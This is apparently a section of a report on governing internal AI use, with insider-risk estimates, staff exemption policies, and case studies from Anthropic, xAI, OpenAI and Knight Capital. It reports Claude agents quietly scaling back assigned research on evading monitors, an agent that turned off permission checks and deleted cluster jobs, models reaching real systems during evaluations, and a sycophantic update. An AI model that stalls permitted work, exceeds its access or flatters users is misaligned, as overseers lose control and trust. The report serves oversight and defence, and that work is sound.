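Even without knowing the rate of misuse, a company can work out how much the number of permission holders matters. Suppose that each holder independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing their access in a given year. In a company with 400 holders, the chance that none of them does so is 0.999 to the power of 400, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of at least one case. With 40 holders, the chance of at least one case is about 4%.

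In general, if *n* people hold deployment permissions and each has a probability *p* of misusing them in a given year, the chance of at least one case that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table repeats the calculation for a rate ten times lower and one ten times higher.

| Yearly chance of misuse per holder | At least one case, 40 holders | At least one case, 400 holders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 4% |
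| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 33% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% | 98% |

Cutting the number of people with deployment permissions from 400 to 40 reduces the risk as much as making all 400 ten times less likely to misuse their access. The company can count and change the number of holders, but it can only guess how likely misuse is. This comparison assumes that the 360 people who lose access are as risky as the 40 who keep it. The benefit may be smaller if those 360 never used the permission and had forgotten they had it, and it disappears if they start borrowing a colleague's key.

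An incomplete inventory of insiders also makes the estimate too low. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing their access in a given year, the chance that at least one of the eight people with direct access to Fernhill's contractor platform does so is 0.8%. Counting all 73 people who can alter the platform raises that to 7%, about nine times as high.

Assuming that permission holders act independently understates the risk in bad years. Dismissals and disputes set off most of the sabotage that Keeney and colleagues studied, and a round of layoffs affects many people at once. Colleagues also copy each other's shortcuts, and one recruiter may approach several members of a team. Suppose that layoffs raise the misuse rate to 1 in 200 in one year out of ten, and that the rate is 1 in 1,800 in the other nine. The long-run average is still 1 in 1,000. For a company with 400 holders, the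 chance of at least one case is about 20% in an ordinary year and 87% in a layoff year. The chance of two or more cases in a layoff year is 59%, compared with 6% under the original assumption. Averaged over all ten years, the chance of at least one case falls from 33% to 27%, so a company that looked only at that number would think it was safer.

The calculation counts a curious glance at a colleague's chat the same as the theft of a model, though losses from insiders vary widely. Among the organisations that Keeney and colleagues studied, 42% lost $20,000 or less, while 2% lost more than $10 million. The calculation also leaves out honest mistakes, which could well be more common than misuse and need their own estimate.

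No published research offers a real figure to replace the 1 in 1,000 for AI companies. CERT counts people who were caught, but not those who had the same access and didn't misuse it. The few incidents that AI companies have disclosed also lack that second count, and a company with poor logs will have fewer to disclose. A developer could start to estimate its own rate by recording every confirmed case and how many people held the relevant permission at the time. With 400 holders and a true rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, it would expect two cases in five years, but would still have about a 14% chance of seeing none.

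## Setting usage rules for staff and controlling exemptions

A company must define staff misuse before it can count cases of it, and its customer policy may not provide that definition. Anthropic's customer policy, for example, doesn't specify who can permit an employee to bypass a safeguard. A staff policy has to set default rules, list the allowed exemptions, name who can grant each one, and state what happens to anyone who breaks the rules without an exemption.

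### Writing the rules

The safest default is to apply the customer rules to everyone who works for the company, including vendors' contractors and the chief executive, on every model and through every tool. The company already maintains those rules, so any change applies to customers and staff on the same day. The default also covers uses that nobody foresaw, whereas with a separate rule book for staff, an employee can reasonably argue that anything missing from it is allowed.

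Some staff could not do their jobs if they had to follow every customer rule. Fernhill, the invented company from the earlier examples, would ban a customer for trying to defeat its filters, but the staff who test those filters have to try. Fernhill therefore lists its exemptions from the customer rules by purpose.

| Purpose | What staff may do that customers may not | Who can grant it | Longest term |
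|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring a model's dangerous abilities | Request prohibited content in one named area, such as toxins | Head of safety | 30 days |
| Testing the filters | Try to defeat them, on a copy that no customer uses | Head of safety | 30 days |
| Investigating abuse | Re-run a banned customer's requests | Head of investigations | 60 days, or until the case closes |
| Repairing a filter that blocks permitted work | Turn off one classifier for one test account | Engineering manager on duty | 24 hours |
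| Rating answers for the vendor | Nothing | Nobody | None |

A purpose is a better basis for an exemption than a job title because a reviewer can check requests against the purpose. If an evaluator has permission to test for help with toxins but asks for malware, the reviewer can see the mismatch, whereas the title "researcher" would cover both. Curiosity is not on Fernhill's list, so an engineer who only wonders what the unfiltered model would say has no grounds for an exemption.

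Fernhill also names a deputy for each approver, because staff who can't reach anyone will look for a way to bypass approval. Nobody may approve their own request. The head of safety approves tests, rather than the head of evaluation, whose deadlines depend on the tests going ahead.

Because staff often share accounts, penalties have to apply to the person rather than the account. Fernhill suspends the permission while it investigates, and can then issue a warning, withdraw the permission permanently or dismiss the employee, within the limits of local employment law. It can't dismiss a vendor's contractor, so its contract requires the vendor to apply the same rules and remove offenders from the project. An employee who promptly reports an honest mistake faces no penalty, since Fernhill would rather hear about a wrong flag the same day than find it a year later. Managers who grant exemptions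 outside the list are also in breach, because otherwise they could approve a request to avoid an argument without risking anything themselves.

### Access tiers and an oversight board

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues proposed a more formal structure for the most advanced AI systems. An internal usage policy would determine who could use such a system and under what conditions, with tiers of access based on need and possibly security clearance. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team would supervise decisions about internal use. They would also enforce the usage policy and the company's published safety commitments through technical monitoring and human review.

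The proposal has several other layers of protection in case one fails. Companies would test a system for scheming before staff used it, share a system card with cleared staff and government agencies, and plan with governments for emergencies. Stix and colleagues drew on industries that handle dangerous pathogens, toxins, new chemicals and pesticides, where they repeatedly found limits on who inside an organisation may use a substance.

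To set tiers based on need, the company has to work out what each group's work requires. A contractor who rates emails written by a chatbot, for example, does not need answers about pathogens. If there is also a board, whoever grants exemptions can report to it instead of to the head of product.

But Stix and colleagues designed the structure to prevent loss of control of a scheming AI and undetected use of AI by a small group to gather power. They excluded misuse and less capable models, so the structure would not cover an employee with a grudge who runs last year's model without filters. A company that borrows it to enforce a usage policy should therefore apply the tiers to settings as well as models. The company may also have to scale the structure down. Fernhill, with 300 employees, could ask a lawyer, the head of safety and an engineer from outside the product teams to meet monthly and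 review every live exemption.

Anthropic has since adopted something similar for one of these decisions. Its August 2026 Risk Report includes a review process that comes before internal deployment. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how the company applied it to Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Staff first used the model only in places with better controls. The review was much shorter than one for a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among key people. thezvi welcomes the process but suggests that the main review should perhaps come before wide internal use, which may be the most dangerous stage. Since the process covers only whether staff get a model, a company still needs rules for what each of them may do with it.

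### How far to relax the rules for research

Researchers have the best case for lighter rules, because too much caution can slow safety work. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misbehave. One agent accepted that this was legitimate research but noted a concern about getting past safety monitoring. It stopped looking for new techniques, only refined old ones, and recorded the decision in the agents' shared notebook. Other agents then did the same. The automated scores looked normal, and a person discovered the change only after three days, by reading the notebook.

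In that experiment, the model itself delayed the work, but a policy of sending every research request through the customer filters could cause similar delays. thezvi is less sure that Claude should have complied, because an attacker could use the same techniques, and would prefer a model that is free to refuse openly.

Removing safeguards for research has also caused harm. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and a misconfiguration at an outside evaluator had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the setup of the test environment.

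Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept conditions on how the tests are run. By default, tests run in an isolated environment with no internet access, and the access keys stay outside it. Every prompt states the targets and the permitted actions. A monitor follows each run, and if the model leaves the agreed scope, it alerts a person and ends the run. Anthropic follows the same practices internally.

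A company could offer its own researchers a similar arrangement, with fewer filters in return for more containment and fuller records. It can also make the rules less burdensome by deciding requests quickly. Fernhill's head of safety answers routine requests the same day, because a researcher who has to wait two weeks may borrow a colleague's access instead.

### Eleven months without the biology filters

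An exemption at Anthropic went wrong on a far larger scale. The company pays outside vendors whose contractors talk to its models and give feedback on the answers. In May 2025 it first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons and record alerts, which send the conversations to reviewers. But traffic from the feedback platforms carried a configuration flag meant only for internal use, and the flag turned off both the blocking and the alerts.

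Anthropic kept the transcripts, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the disclosure. But without alerts, reviewers did not know which ones to open.

The gap lasted until April 2026. By then about 50,000 people had generated some 133 million exchanges, and The Next Web reports that the vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations. They had been vetted by the vendors rather than by Anthropic, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer, who deliberately tries to make a model misbehave.

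After learning of the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during those months for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

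That result is fairly reassuring about the 62 but less so about the red-teamers, whose job an attacker would have wanted. If eight of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had about an even chance of missing all eight. Misuse by a red-teamer may also look exactly like legitimate red-teaming. The Next Web mentions no similar reading of the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams, although employees can misuse a model too.

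Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it believed making a biological weapon would take weeks of help. thezvi agrees that sustained help is the greater danger but points out that an attacker may be missing only one or two pieces, which a single conversation might supply. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that it has similar gaps it doesn't know about, and thezvi considers that the right lesson.

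The discovery also led Anthropic to raise its risk rating for February 2026 from "very low" to "low". Its Risk Report from that month, published while the filters were still off, had not considered the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. According to rud.is, the correction concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons. (Anthropic made the same change to its rating for misaligned models, but because of the incidents in cyber evaluations.) The labels have no strict definitions, as thezvi notes, so the size of the correction is hard to judge. The correction does show that a company can assess its safeguards in good faith and still leave out a route used by 50,000 people.

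Anthropic said it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. A developer could start by searching its settings for every flag with "internal" in its name, then checking whose traffic carries each one.

### A contractor's key and unmonitored agents

In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that contractors on the feedback platforms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The models they could access included Mythos Preview, which the company was withholding from general release. The Next Web reports that the access path stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the contractors could access Mythos Preview with no biology classifier to block its answers.

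Anthropic contained the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the path the same day. The contractors took no model weights and reached no customer data. thezvi thinks they probably did not seek help with biological weapons, and worries more that someone could have collected the model's answers to train a rival model.

In another incident, Anthropic neither logged an employee's AI use nor covered it with automated monitoring. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and the monitoring missed those too. Anthropic learned of the incident when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs on the cluster.

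Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. According to rud.is, Anthropic can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record to check. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. But it acknowledged in its August report that its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive clusters.

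On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had extended this monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use. It was still building controls against accidental use of weakly protected agents, but these may do little to stop someone who chooses the weaker setting on purpose. In the same post, Anthropic described security work it had started in April, before most of these disclosures. It had cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, and retired old configurations and shared internal services. That may have removed other leftovers like the old instructions, though Anthropic did not say so.

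### Designing an exemption

These incidents suggest what an exemption should contain. Suppose a Fernhill evaluator needs unfiltered answers about toxins. The head of safety fills in this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Holder | Ruth Adler, evaluator |
| Granted by | Head of safety, 2 March |
| Purpose | Measure how much help the new chatbot gives with making toxins, before its launch in April |
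| What it turns off | Blocking by the biology classifier |
| Where it applies | The new chatbot, on the evaluation system only |
| Ends | Noon on 1 April, when blocking returns automatically |
| What Fernhill still logs | Every request and answer, and an alert for everything the classifier would have blocked |
| Expected traffic | 600 requests a day, with an alarm at 1,200 |

Fernhill's servers turn off blocking only when they find a current record, so an engineer can't bypass the records by changing a flag. This design works mainly against carelessness and ordinary misuse. A skilled insider might forge a record, and according to rud.is, Anthropic's August report still excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that the company's protection of model weights can stop.

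If every exemption had needed a named holder, the problem with Anthropic's internal-use flag would have been clear from the start, because someone would have had to list some 50,000 people whom the company had never vetted. But the names are only as reliable as the vetting, and an attacker with a red-teaming job would have been on the list with a valid reason. The name also has to come from a personal login, since someone else may have borrowed a key. When an employee's agent starts other agents, the logs should record the employee's name for each one, but none should inherit the exemption automatically.

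"Internal use" describes where traffic comes from, which is not a reason to turn off a filter. A red-teamer could give a reason, but a contractor comparing two drafts of an email could not. Staff can still write something vague, and "research" would probably be accepted at many companies. The stated reason is specific enough if a stranger could use it to decide whether a given request falls under the exemption.

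In *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, Anthropic advises giving an AI agent the narrowest capability that still completes its task. The same principle applies to exemptions. If Anthropic had limited its exemption to red-teaming projects, the filters would have stayed on for everyone else. A narrow scope would also have helped with the contractors' key. Mythos Preview was reachable for only part of the time, which suggests that it was added to a path that was already open. If an exemption or key lists the models it covers, new models are excluded by default.

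With Fernhill's 30-day limit, someone would have had to renew Anthropic's exemption ten times or more before April 2026. People renew things without thinking, so the renewal form should show the past month's traffic, which in this case would have averaged about 12 million exchanges. An expiry date would also have suited the old instructions that turned off the agents' permission checks, since those instructions survived only because nobody looked at them again. A 30-day limit would have done less about the contractors' key, which they used for only weeks. Keys that expire within a day would limit that kind of access better.

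Logging that continues when blocking is off would have helped most. The commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends separate switches for the two, so that turning off a filter can't also hide what it would have caught. If the classifiers had kept recording and had flagged as many transcripts as Claude Sonnet 5 later did, reviewers would have had fewer than four a day to read, although live classifiers might well have raised more false alarms. The commentary also suggests that an independent service write an unalterable receipt before each request goes ahead. Staff can then find gaps in the logs by looking for receipts without a matching entry. A record of this kind might have settled what the agent that deleted the jobs was trying to do. The logs will contain dangerous answers, so the company has to restrict who can read them.

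A traffic alarm has to measure something that the misuse would change. Over the eleven months, the average contractor took part in about eight exchanges a day, too few to trigger any sensible limit on individuals. The total was about 400,000 a day, which should have triggered a limit on the whole exemption if whoever set it expected only internal use. A limit on the number of separate users would also have worked, since 50,000 users would be hard to explain as internal. The contractors with the key may have sent little traffic, so catching them would have required an alarm on any request to a model outside their assigned work. For the agents, the limit would have needed to count deletions instead of requests.

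All of these features depend on someone creating a record, and a flag that predates the system may not have one. The commentary proposes regularly sending a known violation through the filters to check that they respond. One test message through a vendor's platform in May 2025 would have shown that nothing blocked it. But someone has to think of testing that platform, and Anthropic still had not counted it as a source of risk in February 2026. Fernhill therefore sends a test message through every route in its inventory each week and treats any route without a recent result as unfiltered.

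## Reviewing changes to live prompts and settings

An edit to a live prompt or setting can affect everyone who uses the product, whereas an exemption relaxes the rules only for the people it names. In 2025, two such edits embarrassed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot, Grok, replies to posts on Musk's social network, X, where anyone could read the results.

### Two changes to Grok that nobody approved

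In February 2025, a few days after xAI released Grok 3, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X. When they asked to see its reasoning, Grok cited an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI did not hide Grok's system prompt at the time, so users could point to the instruction in it.

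Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change on X. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), he said that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He also said that Musk had played no part, that xAI had removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out, and that the system was working as it should.

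The open prompt let users catch the problem, but apparently nobody inside xAI had caught it. Babuschkin's explanation dealt with the employee's attitude, but someone who had fully absorbed the culture could have made the same edit. He did not explain why the software let one person rewrite the instructions for every user.

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May. Grok's bot on X began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide", the unfounded claim that white South Africans are the victims of organised killing. Newsday (2025) describes the bot raising the subject in replies about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about South Africa. A chatbot's answers normally vary, but these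 made nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that someone had written the response into Grok's instructions.

The replies seemed to have stopped by Thursday. Late that day, nearly two days after the change, xAI explained that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Somebody had "circumvented" the company's existing code review for prompt changes. VentureBeat quotes the full statement, in which xAI made three promises:

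- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch for faulty answers around the clock, in case automated systems missed them.

xAI did not name the person, give a motive, quote the wording or explain how the change got past review. The last omission makes the promised checks hard to judge. "Circumvented" could mean that an administrator used an override, that a colleague approved the edit without reading it, or that the prompt had a second route which review never covered. A stricter approval rule would help with the careless colleague but would do nothing about an uncovered route. Grok itself told users that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but a chatbot has no special knowledge of its developer's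 records, so this adds no evidence.

### How xAI's promises held up

A worse failure followed less than eight weeks later, on 8 July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had changed code upstream of the bot and restored old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. Staff tested parts of the instructions separately to find the lines at fault. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", which led it to add hate speech to threads that were already full of it.

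xAI never called this update unauthorised, so it was presumably a change that the company meant to make. Its promise in May had been about employees who modify the prompt, whereas the July fault arrived through code that changed which instructions the bot received. A reviewer could have approved that code without ever seeing the old lines.

xAI's monitoring also didn't lead to a quick shutdown. The update stayed live for 16 hours, until about three in the afternoon on 8 July, although xAI had noticed the bad replies that morning. Even if staff noticed them only at noon, they took about three hours to switch the bot off. Perhaps they lacked the authority to do it themselves, or hoped to find the cause first.

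Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison suggested making the repository update automatically.

xAI did keep publishing for a while. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3, the bot on X and other features, and credited the company with regular releases. But by late May 2026, according to the tracking site SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, nobody had changed the repository for six months. xAI might have left every prompt alone for that long, but it is likelier that the published copies had fallen behind. In July 2026 it released the code of its programming tool, Grok Build, including the main system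 prompt. Willison (2026), in *13 posts tagged “xai”*, notes that the release came as a single upload with no history, so readers could not see what had changed over time.

No public evidence shows whether xAI kept the mandatory review or the monitoring team through 2026. The company has since become part of SpaceX, and some of the people who made the promises may no longer work there. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports staff departures and a remark by Musk in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up".

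Grok's next major scandal involved features that xAI offered on purpose, not a rogue edit. SpaceX warned investors of harm from Grok's "Spicy" modes, including sexual images of people who had not consented. *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, puts the amount set aside for possible litigation losses at more than $500 million. Reviewing staff changes protects the product a company intends to offer, but it does much less when what the company intends is harmful, as may be the case when a leader orders the change.

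### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI had a much more thorough review process than any xAI has described, but in April 2025 it still released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

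OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the failure. The update combined several training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts talk to the model, and tried it on a small share of users. The automated tests looked good and the users seemed to like the model, as people often do when someone agrees with them. Some of the experts felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and released it. None of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it.

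OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night, staff edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. Editing the live prompt was OpenAI's fastest remedy, though the same power had caused trouble at xAI. A company that made every prompt edit wait for days of review would have left users with the faulty model for longer.

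OpenAI then added sycophancy tests and promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when the evidence is hard to quantify. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce small changes as well as large ones. The new tests should help catch another sycophantic model, but they may miss faults that nobody has thought of, and OpenAI conceded that its tests won't catch everything. A company also needs a way to notice faults after release and undo them quickly.

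### Knight Capital's reused flag

Flags are harder to review than prompts. A reviewer can at least read a prompt, but a flag's value may be just "yes" or "no", and its effect depends on code elsewhere. In 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital reused an old flag and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission traced the error in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

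The flag had once turned on a trading function called Power Peg, which split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A counter stopped it when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the system without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

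In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. It reused Power Peg's flag for the new code and intended to delete Power Peg. A technician installed the new code on seven servers but missed the eighth. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

The programme opened on 1 August. Orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still held Power Peg, so the attempted repair spread the fault to them.

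Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed such messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode, and it fined Knight $12 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses had pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

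The SEC also criticised how Knight responded to an earlier accident. In October 2011 a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. xAI may have made a similar mistake in May when it promised new checks on prompt edits, and in July a code update caused the same kind of problem.

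Knight Capital found out about its problem within the hour because it was losing about $10 million a minute. A flag that turns off a classifier loses the company no money at first, which helps explain how Anthropic's internal-use flag lasted eleven months.

### Taking a change through review

Fernhill, the invented company from the earlier examples, now replaces its unreviewed prompt editor with a procedure for reviewing changes. A useful model is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Three of its controls apply directly. CM-3 covers how to handle changes, CM-4 covers how to analyse their effects beforehand, and CM-5 limits who may make them. A number in brackets, as in CM-3(2), marks an addition that strengthens the basic control.

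NIST wrote these controls for computer systems in general. But it defines a configuration setting as a changeable parameter that affects a system's security, privacy or functionality, so the definition covers system prompts as well as flags.

| Step | What Fernhill requires | Closest NIST control |
|---|---|---|
| Version record | The software keeps every version for two years, with its author, approver and time | CM-3, on keeping records; CM-5(1), on automatic audit records |
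| Stated purpose | The author writes what users should notice, and what should stay the same | CM-3, on proposing and justifying a change |
| Risk tier | The software sets a tier according to what the change touches; the author may raise it but not lower it | CM-3, on deciding which changes to control; CM-4 |
| Behavioural tests | The old and new versions answer the same 600 requests on a test server | CM-3(2), on testing; CM-4(1), on separate test environments |
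| Approval | Live servers refuse any version without a recorded approval | CM-3(1), on blocking unapproved changes; CM-5(4), on two-person approval |
| Staged release | 1% of conversations get the change for three hours, then 10% for three hours, then all | No direct match; CM-4(2) requires a check afterwards that controls still work |
| Automatic reversal | The last approved version returns if harmful answers pass a set limit | CM-3(5), for unauthorised changes |

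Suppose a support manager at Fernhill wants to correct the chatbot, which has been promising refunds in three days when the bank takes five. She adds a line to the prompt and states that its purpose is to have the chatbot tell customers who ask about refunds "five days", and to change nothing else. The testers can then check for unintended changes as well as the intended one. When they run the new prompt, the chatbot answers refund questions correctly but also mentions refunds to people asking about passwords. She rewrites the line to apply only when a customer brings up refunds.

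The May change to Grok had the same fault on a larger scale, and a few test questions about baseball would probably have exposed it. The February instruction would have been harder to find with tests because it affected answers to only a narrow range of questions. A colleague who read the line would easily have seen the problem, so Fernhill needs both tests and a person who reads the changes.

Fernhill sorts changes into three risk tiers, which determine who approves them. Corrections of fact and spelling are low risk, and new instructions about tone or behaviour are medium. Anything that affects a safeguard, the logs, or the treatment of a named person or political topic is high risk and needs two-person approval. Both of Grok's unreviewed edits would have been high risk. Every change goes through the same basic tests, because wording is a poor guide to risk. For example, "Keep it engaging"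 would have been medium risk at most, but it was among the lines xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler.

The tests have to use the same model customers will get. Willison quotes the developer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt could fully explain Grok's behaviour in July because, he argued, a similar prompt change would not push other companies' models into Nazism. A prompt that is harmless with one model may be dangerous with another, so Fernhill also retests its current prompt whenever it changes the model.

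A test set can find only fairly common faults. If a change spoils 1 answer in 200, the chance that 600 independent test requests reveal at least one bad answer is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 95%. For a fault that affects 1 answer in 10,000, Fernhill would need about 30,000 requests for the same chance. These figures hold only if the tests can detect a bad answer, which OpenAI's tests did not do in April.

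A flag goes through the same steps, with a few additions. If the flag affects a safeguard, Fernhill now requires approval to create it and for each change to its value. Each flag's record lists everything the flag controls and its removal date. Engineers may not reuse a flag's name, and when they retire a flag they delete the code behind it. Under these rules, Knight's technician could still have missed a server, but the old function would have been gone, so the new flag could not have activated it. Software also compares all the servers after each release and reports any that differ.

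Emergencies need a faster route. At Fernhill, an on-call engineer acting alone can restore the last approved version or add a restriction from a list that the head of safety approved in advance. New wording requires a second person, and a reviewer looks at every emergency change the next morning.

Reversing a change can also go wrong, as it did at Knight. Fernhill therefore saves the prompt, flags, model and supporting code as one set, restores them together, and practises this every month. NIST's version of automatic reversal, CM-3(5), provides for alerts or a shutdown only when somebody makes an unauthorised change. It could have applied to the May edit, but it would not have applied to OpenAI's update, which had every approval it needed. Fernhill adds a trigger based on how the chatbot behaves.

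A customer who hears that a supplier "follows NIST" should ask which parts. NIST sorts its controls into baselines, which are standard sets for systems at different levels of risk. According to CSF Tools' *CM-3*, the moderate baseline includes testing a change before release, but only the high baseline includes software that blocks a change until somebody approves it. Neither includes automatic responses to unauthorised changes. A company could therefore meet the moderate baseline and still have a prompt editor that lets an employee save a change nobody has approved.

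### Releasing a change in stages

Tests and approval reduce the number of bad changes, and a staged release limits how many people the remaining ones affect. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations an hour and staff catch a fault after three hours. The fault would affect 30 million conversations if the change went to all of them at once, but 300,000 if it went to only 1%.

Staging still helps when detection is slower, although the fault affects more conversations. Under Fernhill's schedule, a fault that takes five hours to catch would spend three hours at 1% and two at 10%. At the same volume, it would affect 300,000 conversations in the first stage and 2 million in the second, compared with 50 million under a full release.

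These sums may be optimistic, because they depend on staff noticing the fault as quickly in a small group as in a large one. If a company relies on complaints, a release to 1% of conversations produces them at a hundredth of the rate of a full release. If staff would notice only after the complaints from 30 million conversations, the small release would need 300 hours to generate them, and the schedule would have the change reaching everyone long before then.

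The company therefore has to search for harmful answers. At 1%, the example chatbot has 100,000 conversations an hour on the new version. A fault that produces a harmful answer in 1 conversation in 10,000 would produce about ten an hour. The company could run a classifier on every conversation and compare the number of harmful answers with the number in a group of the same size on the old version. Staff who read a random 1,000 conversations an hour would have only about a 10% chance each hour of seeing a harmful answer.

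The value of a staged release also depends on what the company measures. OpenAI tried its update on a small share of users, and the update passed because the trial measured whether people liked it. Knight also installed its new code in stages, over several days from 27 July, but the exchange's programme did not open until 1 August, so the early stages never carried the orders that would have triggered the fault. A stage should include the kind of traffic the change is meant to affect.

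The software should choose the first 1% of conversations at random, because an insider who could choose them might aim a harmful change at a few people and keep it small enough to avoid the alarm. But Fernhill releases urgent restrictions to everyone at once, since starting at 1% would leave the other 99% of conversations without the added protection. It then watches for wrongly blocked answers.

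### Publishing the prompt

xAI's proposal to let the public watch its prompts has some evidence behind it. In February, outsiders found an instruction that the company had missed, and xAI removed it as soon as they complained. After the July incident, xAI tweaked Grok 4, which had been searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, and anyone could read the new instruction on GitHub. The Decoder (2025) found a developer's comment there explaining that this was not the right policy for a "truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the model itself was on the way. Critics could see both the remedy and the fact that it was temporary.

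In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only two of the eight developers it reviewed, Anthropic and xAI, published their system prompts. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude.ai website and apps since August 2024, along with a log of changes. It does not publish prompts for the API, and Willison reported that the published text left out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks signatories to include the system prompt in their report on each model.

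Readers of a repository see only the copy of the prompt that the company last uploaded, though, whereas the February users had better evidence because they questioned the running chatbot. In July that difference misled Willison, a careful reader. WSJ's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* reports that on 6 July xAI published an instruction that Grok's answers "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". When the antisemitic posts began two days later, Willison guessed that this line and a neighbouring one were the cause. xAI then blamed other lines, which it had never published.

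Asking the chatbot for its prompt can also fail, because it may refuse or give the wrong text. Grok 4 Heavy refused one user who asked for its instructions. Willison later thought that the refusal might have been a display fault, and that another user who obtained a prompt might have been shown the one for ordinary Grok 4. Fortune (2025) reported that after OpenAI's April update, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's hidden prompt and compared it with the version after the rollback. The differences could have encouraged flattery, but OpenAI traced the main fault to training, and reading the prompt would not reveal a fault of that kind.

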